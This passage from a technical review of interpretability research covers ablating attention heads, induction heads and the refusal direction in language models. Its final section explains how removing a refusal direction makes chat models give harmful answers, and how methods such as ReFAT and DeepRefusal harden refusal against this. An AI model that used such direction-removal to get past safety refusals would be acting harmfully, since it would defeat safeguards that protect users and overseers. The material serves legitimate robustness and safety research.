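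A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a head adds a quantity s to the residual stream, where s varies from sentence to sentence and has nothing to do with the task. A later layer has learned to subtract it:

output = x + s − s = x.

A model that had never had the head would have nothing to cancel and would work perfectly, so suppressing the head during training would leave the behaviour intact. Deleting the head after training makes it look necessary, because the output becomes x − s, which is wrong for almost every sentence. BERT's grammar got worse under training-time suppression, so syntactic attention is probably not vestigial in this sense, unless the penalty did the damage in another way.

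*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) also reports entanglement in grammatical features. In most cases, ablating features that respond to ungrammatical sentences also affected how the models treated well-formed ones, so the features were not specific to grammatical errors.

A finished model can also depend on a component that played almost no part when the ability first appeared. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the agreement between subject and verb through the training of Pythia-1b, a language model with public checkpoints. The model had to prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". By step 2,000 of 143,000 it got 99% of the pairs right, and two heads in its last layer carried almost all of the information from the subject. By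 step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important. Yao and colleagues measured a component's necessity as

(G − G_ablated) / G,

where G is the average log-probability advantage of the correct verb. Replacing the later head's output with its average lowered G from 3.48 to 1.15 in the final model, so the head was 67% necessary. But the model had learned agreement when this head contributed next to nothing. The leading heads also changed in all ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. A penalty on one named head could therefore miss the mechanism simply because it had moved, which is a reason to penalize a type of attention in all heads at once, as Chen and colleagues did.

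As a further reason to doubt that the pattern matters, they report that UAS does not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random seed. This is weak evidence against necessity, because all the models have a UAS between about 0.38 and 0.46 and a BLiMP average close to 0.83 or 0.84. Even if a structure is indispensable, accuracy may not correlate with it among models that all have enough of it. The reported R² values, −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, mainly reflect the different scales of the measurements and do not measure correlation. They are roughly what the formula gives if the BLiMP score or the loss is used directly as the prediction of UAS, with no fitted line.

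### Is the promoted model a control?

The promoted models were trained with the same kind of extra loss term, but with the opposite sign. Their ordinary loss was far worse than the suppressed models' and their GLUE scores were lower, yet their BLiMP accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of ordinary models. So adding a loss term based on parsed text does not by itself ruin a model's grammar, and BLiMP accuracy does not simply follow a model's general quality.

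Promotion is still not a matched control, because it encourages the attention that suppression discourages. It therefore cannot show what happens to a model that must avoid attending to nearby words. It also gives the model information from a parser, which may improve its grammar and so hide any harm the regularizer does. Chen and colleagues do not state the λ they used for promotion, so the two interventions may also differ in strength.

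In their appendices, Chen and colleagues check that the abrupt changes do not come from the size of the training steps or the choice of metric, and they adjust for training time after release. But none of their runs applies the penalty to irrelevant word pairs, which would be a closer control. They acknowledge that the penalty might affect some related factor, but reply that it targets syntax directly, so the cause is either syntactic attention or something closely associated with it. But attention to nearby words is also closely associated with syntactic attention, and it is a much less specific explanation.

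Ablations of finished models more often include random controls. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports ablations in seven models. Removing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered BLiMP performance by 7.61% on average, while removing a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%. The random control lets a reader judge how much of the larger drop came from deleting units of any kind.

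Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, repeated the suppression in a two-layer GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, reads only from left to right. With a penalty of λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose at all. BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. The effect is therefore not limited to BERT, although a stronger penalty would do more damage under either explanation.

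Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well a model predicts the time people take to read each word, and the suppressed models generally did this better than the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox removed single heads at checkpoints around the point in training when specialised heads form. Removing some of these heads strongly affected how well the model predicted reading times, but the results were mixed. No correlation between how syntactic a head was and the effect of removing it stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

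The left-to-right design raises another doubt about the penalty's target. To choose the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a left-to-right model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", as Yao and colleagues observed in Pythia. The penalty does not cover attention between those two words, so if agreement suffers anyway, the damage must have spread beyond the links the penalty covers or affected an earlier step. Aoyama and Wilcox describe only the overall BLiMP score, which does not separate agreement from other grammar.

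They also trained models with a similar penalty on attention that copies earlier text. Those models could have served as a rough control, but the BLiMP comparison covers only the syntactic penalty. A better control would penalize attention between unrelated words that are as far apart as the related ones, with λ adjusted so that total attention falls by the same amount. If BLiMP accuracy fell as much, the loss of local attention would explain the result without any special role for grammar.

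## Copying heads and learning from examples: the training signal withheld

Language models also form induction heads, which are attention heads that copy from earlier text. These heads may explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In the experiment introduced earlier, Şahin and colleagues tested this by removing most of the reward for copying. Their study has the matched control that the BERT experiments lacked.

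### How an induction head copies

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. C followed B the first time, so C is a good guess for the next token. Barez and colleagues describe how two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also holds a record of B. At the second B, the other head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and makes C more likely. The rule works for any tokens, even in an order that never appeared in training.

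To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence r₁ … r_s twice and compute each head's prefix-matching score:

(1/(s−1)) Σ_{i=1}^{s−1} A_{s+i, i+1}.

Here A_{s+i, i+1} is the attention from the second copy of r_i to the first copy of r_{i+1}. A head scores 1 if it always puts all its attention on the token that followed the current token in the first copy. The score measures only where a head attends, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also requires an induction head to make the token it attends to more likely.

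Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. When a change in architecture altered when the heads formed, the timing of the improvement changed to match. They proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They described their evidence as causal for small models but only correlational for large ones.

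They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most other researchers use few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few worked examples. The two measures can give different results, and much of the dispute about induction heads depends on which one a study uses.

### Removing the heads from finished models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. Removing the induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%.

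Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that such results partly reflect function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, insert a head's average output from correct prompts, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely. Induction heads tend to score fairly high on this test too, so an experimenter who removes them may also remove some function-vector heads by accident.

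Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from 12 models while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell by about as much as it did after removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same difference between the two measures in three further models. The two that gained layers during training or reused layers relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

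Trained models also have a second way to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads that copy the meaning of whole words. When they removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a passage, the model paraphrased it instead. It could no longer copy nonsense, but its ability to translate was largely unaffected.

These ablations suggest that large models depend little on pure induction heads for few-shot tasks. But Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. They speculate that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could be necessary for learning that mechanism even though the finished model hardly needs them. Only an intervention during training can test this.

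### Why a penalty on attention failed

Şahin and colleagues first tried the approach that Chen and colleagues had used on syntactic attention, adding the average prefix-matching score to the loss. When they computed the score on separate random sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text. When they computed it on the training text itself, the score fell everywhere, but the model could still repeat random sequences. Its heads had learned to attend one position later, which can hold the same information because a previous-token head writes each token into the position after it.

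The model compensated by copying with a slightly shifted version of the same mechanism. An experimenter who checked only the prefix-matching score would have wrongly concluded that copying does not need induction heads.

Resetting the heads also failed. In a model with 160 million parameters, Şahin and colleagues replaced a head's weights with random ones whenever its score passed 0.3. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. It kept learning to copy as long as the training data rewarded copying, so they changed the reward.

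### HAPAX

They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. Under the rule from the first section, when a pair of neighbouring tokens recurs, predicting the second token does not count towards the loss. That token remains in the model's input. A repeated token still counts if the token before it is different, because an induction head could not have predicted it.

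The main experiment compares two models with a billion parameters each, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens. A stricter variant also treats tokens with similar representations as the same, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It leaves out 52.5% of tokens, compared with 31.7% for HAPAX.

Copying fell by every measure. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% lower. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it formed gradually over 1,800 steps. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

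HAPAX withholds the reward for copying and also pushes the model away from it. Once "Mr Patel" has appeared, the word after another "Mr" counts in training only if it is a different one, such as "Jones", so the token that followed last time is wrong in every case that counts. This may explain why six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the repeated token less likely, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

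### What the models could still learn

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list in the prompt. For instance, the correct answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo". Each prompt in the test had five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. A second version of the test excluded examples with the same answer as the question.

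| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
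| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, and in the answer-excluded test accuracy began to rise at about the same time in both models. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and removing them hurt performance. This counts against the idea that they can develop only after many strong induction heads have formed, though a few weak induction heads might still be enough to trigger their development.

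The large drop was in the three sentence-level tasks: news topics, sentiment and multiple-choice questions. These have few possible answers, so a model can score well by copying labels from the examples. The ordinary model seems to have done this, since its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the examples didn't include the right label.

However, the answer-excluded test favours HAPAX. In these prompts the same token, such as a colon, comes before every answer, and HAPAX trains a model to avoid whatever followed that token earlier. This helps when the correct answer is excluded from the examples. A larger HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 28.8% on sentiment with ordinary prompts and 86.7% when the answer was excluded. A model that had learned to judge sentiment would do well on both. The overall lead of 22.1% to 15.1% is therefore weak evidence that HAPAX improves learning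 from examples.

Tasks with many possible answers are better evidence, because neither copying nor avoiding earlier answers helps much. With ordinary prompts, HAPAX raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.2% on past tenses, from 63.9% to 76.6% on plurals and from 29.6% to 42.3% on capital cities. The models were also more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning something from the prompt.

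The stricter variant did worse, at 10.9% with ordinary prompts, although it matched the ordinary model on capitals and beat it on translation. It may have lost abilities that depend on copying, or it may just have learned less because only 47.5% of tokens counted toward the training loss.

Şahin and colleagues also computed Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse during HAPAX training. The two models did not differ significantly on tokens that copying could not predict, and neither showed a sudden rise on them. The original measure therefore mostly tracks copying. Induction heads may well explain most in-context learning as that measure defines it, but few-shot learning can develop without induction heads forming suddenly.

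### The random-masking control

Leaving out almost a third of the training signal could damage a model whichever tokens it affects. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that left out the same number of tokens from each passage but chose them at random. The architecture, data and random seed were the same. After 5,000 steps the results were:

| Training | Accuracy at copying random sequences | Loss on held-out text |
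|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random masking differs from HAPAX only in which tokens it leaves out, and it barely affected copying, so the drop under HAPAX came from that choice of tokens. If random masking had also reduced copying to 13%, the experiment would not have shown an effect specific to repeated text.

The control ran for about a quarter as long as the main experiment, and the published comparison covers copying and loss but not the 34 tasks. In two extra pairs of runs, answer-excluded accuracy was still below 3% at step 3,000, so step 5,000 is early for judging few-shot learning. One successful run is enough to show that few-shot learning can survive HAPAX, so these limits matter mainly for the improvements on past tenses and plurals, which need a comparison with random masking at the end of training.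 The stricter variant has no control that leaves out 52.5% at random.

Copying also seems to have partly recovered after step 5,000. If the ordinary model's accuracy stayed near 94%, a final drop of 66% puts the HAPAX model's accuracy at roughly 30%, up from 13.3% at step 5,000. Some of the remaining copying may come from the random starting weights. When Şahin and colleagues inserted previous-token information from a partly trained model into an untrained one, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads that scored highest at the end of HAPAX training responded to this information. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that few-shot learning needs a small amount of copying.

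The main results come from one seed per condition. In the extra pairs of runs, which used two other seeds and different hardware, 8 and 9 heads passed the 80% threshold with ordinary training, compared with 1 and 2 with HAPAX. The HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 25.2% with ordinary prompts, and its ordinarily trained counterpart scored 23.0%.

### Promoting the heads instead

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the opposite and rewarded copying, by mixing repeated random sequences into the training text while keeping total compute the same. In their two smaller model sizes, induction heads formed in earlier layers than usual. Few-shot performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At a billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had earlier and stronger induction heads and did best on tasks similar to those in the HAPAX study.

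They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At a billion parameters, this reduced the ordinary model's score on those tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the model that had trained on repeated sequences, the reductions were 14.5% and 2.6%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the training on repeated sequences created spare copies, so the model depended less on any particular head. But the random control was noisy. In the smallest ordinary model, removing random heads improved the score by 17%.

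### Fixing activations throughout training

HAPAX still allows the network to form induction heads. A stricter method, clamping, sets chosen activations to fixed values at every training step. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used clamping on a model with two layers of eight attention heads. The model saw two images with arbitrary labels, then a third image that matched one of the first two, and had to give the label of the matching image.

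Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Head 3, the strongest, achieved about 98% accuracy with all the others off, but the other seven together did about as well. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active. Every run reached near-perfect accuracy, though somewhat later than usual. The additional heads speed up learning, but no particular one is necessary. These runs do not test whether the model could learn the task with no induction head at all.

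Clamping can also supply part of a mechanism in finished form, to find out what delays the rest. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with three quantities that the model has to learn as a product. In the simplest case the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²,

and the slope for a is −bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, the size of this slope is about 0.01, so a hardly moves until b and c have grown. With b and c clamped at 1, it is 0.9. Learning is then fast from the start, without the usual long plateau and sudden drop in the loss.

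In the real model, they found three parts that interact in this way: passing each token to the next position, matching the current image to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. When they supplied the first two, the model's ability to copy developed smoothly. Induction heads can therefore appear suddenly even if none of their parts does.

The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. A new model given the trained first layer of another learned much faster if both had started from the same seed. Models from different seeds store the same information along different directions, so a component or direction from one run may mean little in another.

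### Blocking directions of learning

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, intervened on the gradient, the set of slopes that training uses to change the weights. He first trained a small model normally and recorded how its weights moved. A standard matrix decomposition split this movement into separate directions, each a fixed pattern of change across many weights. He ranked the directions by their effect on the model's output, then restarted from the same initial weights and replaced every gradient g with

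g − UUᵀg,

where the columns of U are the top one, three or five directions. This is the formula for removing directions from activations, applied to weight changes, so the weights can never move along the blocked directions.

The model had 13,472 weights and was trained on a simple copying task. Each short sequence contained a pair of adjacent tokens and ended with the first token of that pair repeated, and the model had to predict the second. The table shows accuracy on held-out sequences after 7,000 training steps, averaged over five seeds. Without blocking, accuracy was 95.7%.

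| Directions blocked | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the largest effect on the output | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Others along which the weights had moved by a similar amount | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| The top directions, scrambled within each group of weights | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Both controls did far less harm. One blocked a similar amount of weight movement, and the other blocked the same number of directions, with the same size in each part of the network. The damage therefore depends on which weights would have moved together.

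However, the directions come from a completed run with the same starting weights, so the intervention blocks the path by which that model had learned. The blocked models were also still improving when training stopped at step 10,000. With three directions blocked, accuracy had risen to 35.6% by then, so the models might have learned by another path with more training.

The experiment also provides little evidence about induction heads, although they could solve the task. The model had only one layer, and an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. Honarvar's model must have learned the task in some other way, perhaps helped by having only six possible content tokens.

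## Refusal: removing its direction before and after training

HAPAX withheld the reward for copying but did not alter the copying heads. The main training experiments on refusal instead keep rewarding refusal and remove the direction that the model normally uses for it. Other researchers have removed the same direction from models that were already trained, so the two kinds of test can be compared fairly directly for refusal.

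### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. A chat model wraps each instruction in a fixed template, and a few template tokens come between the instruction and the answer. At each of these positions i, and at each layer l, they took the difference between the two average activations:

r_i^(l) = μ_i^(l) − ν_i^(l),

where μ is the average on harmful instructions and ν the average on harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidate vectors. Using a further 32 instructions of each kind, they chose the vector that best prevented refusal when they removed it and best caused refusal when they added it, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They then deleted this one direction at every layer and token with the projection described earlier, h − r rᵀh.

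The claim that this direction is "necessary and sufficient" is based on two tests with new instructions. With the direction removed, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer. Adding it at a single layer made models refuse harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be harmful.

The effect of removing a finished model's refusal direction can depend on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Llama-2 models come with a system prompt that includes safety guidelines. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without the prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70B model, the figure with the prompt was 4.4%. Llama-2 could therefore often refuse without the direction when it had the prompt. A system prompt made little difference to Qwen-7B, which gave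 harmful answers to 79.2% of requests with it and 74.8% without. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the contrast between the two model families.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted component. Projection sets it to zero, but Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that activations on harmless prompts do not average near zero along this direction in Llama-3-8B. Setting the component to zero may therefore fail to stop refusal, or may produce activations that do not normally occur in the model. For this reason, they set it to its average on harmless prompts.

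Restoring activation along the refusal direction gives further evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. Adversarial prompts, which are written to get past refusal, tend to lower this activation. Coalson and Hong tested a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B that gave harmful answers to 82.0% of one set of these prompts. When they restored the missing activation, the rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left the rate at 80.0%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

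### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, but chat models also decline for other reasons, for example because a question leaves out essential information or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

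The cosine determines how much of one direction survives when an experimenter removes another. If r and s both have length 1 and their cosine is c, removing r from s leaves

s − c r, which has length √(1 − c²).

At c = 0.5, 87% of the length remains, so removing the safety direction should leave the other kinds of refusal partly working. In the experiment, models without that direction still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities.

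Joad and colleagues also computed a mixed direction from prompts drawn in turn from all 11 categories. Removing this direction stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 81.1% in Gemma-2-9B and 69.5% in Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the categories share a component. Geometry helps explain why a mixed direction works better than one from a single category. If 11 directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them. Removing the average deletes 55% of each direction's squared length, whereas removing one of the other ten directions deletes 25%. A sparse autoencoder similarly had some features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style.

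The effect of removing only the safety direction is less clear. Joad and colleagues write that removing it makes safety refusals collapse. But in a pooled test, removing the direction closest to Arditi and colleagues' direction stopped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 14.1% in Llama-3-8B and 1.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Six of the 11 categories concern safety or content policy, so these figures look too low to fit that claim if the pool represents the categories evenly.

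Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma-2-9B, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline, but also at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. "Sufficient" therefore means only that adding a direction can trigger refusal, not that the direction determines which requests the model refuses.

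### ReFAT: removing a direction that moves

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction was often missing. They call the method refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. Its loss is

L(θ) = −p E_h[log f_θ(y | x, H(x) − R)] − (1 − p) E_h[log f_θ(y | x, H(x))] − E_u[log f_θ(y | x, H(x))].

Here f_θ(y | x, …) is the probability of the desired answer y to request x, H(x) is the activations, and R holds one difference-of-means vector per layer. E_h is an average over harmful requests, for which the desired answer is a refusal, and E_u is an average over harmless requests with helpful answers. The first term rewards refusal with the direction removed, and the second rewards refusal with it present. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so each case occurred about half the time.

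The direction changes as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recomputed R every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, they subtracted it only in the eighth layer and above.

Subtracting R removes less information than projection does. Suppose harmful requests average 5 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, so R has length 4. A harmful request at 6 moves to 0 under projection, to 2 under ReFAT's subtraction, and to 1 under the later ablation test, which inserts the harmless average. Subtraction makes the two groups' averages equal but keeps the differences between individual harmful requests, which the model could still use.

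Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same refusals with p = 0, so nothing was removed. This matched run shows the effect of the refusal data alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, normal running | Harmful answers, direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
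|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.4% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 4.91% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 7.60% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 13.5% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 5.79% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 28.7% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal training | 5.10% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
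| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 5.17% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

Removing the direction from Llama-3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers by 46 percentage points after ordinary refusal training, but by only about 3 after ReFAT. The increase fell from 57 points to 15 in Mistral-7B, and from 39 to 14 in Gemma-7B. ReFAT therefore made all three models much less dependent on the direction, although Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B still relied on it somewhat. With the direction left in place, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often after ReFAT than after ordinary refusal training, but this difference could easily be noise because the test had at most 400 requests.

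The matched run isolates the effect of the subtraction, but it does not show whether the choice of direction mattered. A run that subtracted random vectors of the same length would test that, but Yu and colleagues did not include one. The closest substitutes are two methods that disturb a model's internal values in whatever way most encourages harmful answers. After the direction was removed from Llama-3-8B, the rates of harmful answers were 36.5% and 45.0% with these methods, compared with 10.4% with ReFAT.

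Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found something similar in Llama-2-7B. They tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training and scored 45.0% in the comparison above. With its own refusal direction removed, the model trained this way refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary chat model. The confidence intervals overlap, so the method may not have increased dependence on the direction, but it clearly did not reduce it much.

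Yu and colleagues also do not specify whether they recomputed the refusal direction for each trained model before removing it in the final test. The next experiment shows how much this choice can matter.

### DeepRefusal: refusal moves

Xie and colleagues, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computed a single direction before training and removed it at random places during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, first draws a number Q_l for each layer, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It then draws M_{l,t} in the same way for each layer l and token t. The activation becomes

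h − Q_l M_{l,t} r rᵀh,

so removal happens only when both numbers are 1. The chance of removal at any given point is therefore p², which is 9% at p = 0.3 and 25% at p = 0.5. The method makes separate draws for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Unlike ReFAT, it also removes the direction on harmless training examples.

The training data contained 2,000 harmful requests with refusals, including examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. It also contained 4,000 ordinary harmless requests and 500 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on this data with six values of p, then tested each model with two different directions:

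| p | Chance of removal at each point | Harmful answers, original direction removed | Harmful answers, model's own direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

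The original direction comes from the chat model before this training. Xie and colleagues call its removal "Refusal-Transfer", because they transfer the direction from one model to another. In their "Refusal" test, they compute a new direction on the model under evaluation.

The two tests agree at p = 0 but give very different results at p = 0.3. The p = 0.3 model had nearly stopped relying on the original direction, yet it still relied heavily on one direction of its own. The most natural explanation is that refusal moved to a different direction during training. An experimenter who tested only the original direction would have concluded that the model no longer depended on any single direction.

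A partial rotation of the old direction might be enough to produce the gap between the tests. Xie and colleagues do not report the angle between the old and new directions, but if its cosine were 0.7, removing the old direction would leave 71% of the new one's length, by the formula √(1 − c²).

At p = 0.5 and above, removing either direction had little effect, perhaps because the model was using several directions at once to refuse. Removing refusal directions constructed in three other ways also produced at most 1.3% harmful answers at p = 0.5. The result only partly carried over to Llama-2-7B. At the same setting, that model gave no harmful answers with the original direction removed, but 36.9% of its answers were harmful with its own direction removed.

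Refusal can also come to depend on a different direction when nothing is suppressed during training. Xie and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B ordinary refusal training. Removing the original model's refusal direction produced harmful answers 90.4% of the time before this training and 20.7% after it, but removing the trained model's own direction still produced them 73.3% of the time. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three different objectives and largely the same data. In every model, the objectives produced different refusal directions, and all of them differed from the base model's.

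Any test after training should therefore recompute the direction. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) extracts a new direction at each checkpoint and measures the relative drop in refusals when that direction is removed.

### Why recomputing worked in one study and failed in the other

ReFAT's results support updating the direction in case refusal moves during training. But when Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction as ReFAT does, the result was hardly better than training without any removal. The rate of harmful answers was 69.3% with the original direction removed and 75.8% with the model's own direction removed. Giving each layer its own direction, which ReFAT also does, failed as well, with rates of 74.5% and 77.4%.

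One possible reason is the quality of the directions. Xie and colleagues report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal when added or removed. Removing a direction that does not carry refusal does not push training toward another mechanism for it. ReFAT has no step to check its directions either, so this explains Xie and colleagues' failure better than ReFAT's success.

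The tests may explain more. Yu and colleagues altered each layer along that layer's own vector in both training and testing. Xie and colleagues tested every model with a single direction at all layers, which resembles how they trained their main model but not the two variants. Each method may have done best on the test that most resembled its training. Yu and colleagues' test also seems milder. It raised harmful answers in the original Llama-3-8B to only 53.3%, compared with 92.5% in Xie and colleagues' test, although the two studies used different requests and judged answers differently.

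Recomputing the direction can also fail if training removes only the latest one, because refusal can move to another direction and later return to an earlier one. Coalson and Hong tested this by training two versions of Llama-3-8B for ten rounds, finding a new direction in each round. They trained one version with all the directions found so far removed, and the other with only the latest removed. When they removed all ten directions at once after training, the first version gave harmful answers to 1% of requests and the second to 97%.

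The recomputed run in the DeepRefusal study may also have had a problem. On a separate attack test, it gave harmful answers 76.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the main model. The only other DeepRefusal variant with such a high figure was trained without the examples in which a bad start turns into a refusal, and the recomputed run may have lacked them too. Their absence alone would not explain the run's dependence on the direction, since the variant without them gave almost no harmful answers under either removal, but the possibility makes the run a less reliable comparison.

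No replication has resolved this question. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparisons because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

### How much dependence remains

A direction computed from averages may not be the one that most affects refusal. Coalson and Hong also searched for directions by optimisation, adjusting a vector until adding or removing it had the strongest effect on refusal. In a DeepRefusal version of Llama-3-8B, 16.0% of answers were harmful after they removed the average-based direction, and 37.5% after they removed the optimised one. Xie and colleagues' tests had suggested that the model's refusals hardly depended on the direction. The two groups used different test requests, but both percentages come from Coalson and Hong's tests, so the gap between them is due to the search method alone.

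Coalson and Hong's own model also still depended partly on single directions. They searched for directions again after training. Removing the average-based direction produced no harmful answers, but removing the optimised one made 17.0% of answers harmful. This test is stricter than removing the ten directions the model had trained without.

The first five of the ten directions were active on harmful requests in the finished model, but activity along the last five was close to zero. Removing ten directions therefore does not necessarily remove ten working mechanisms. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds of training may have built non-linear ways of refusing, which no single direction captures.

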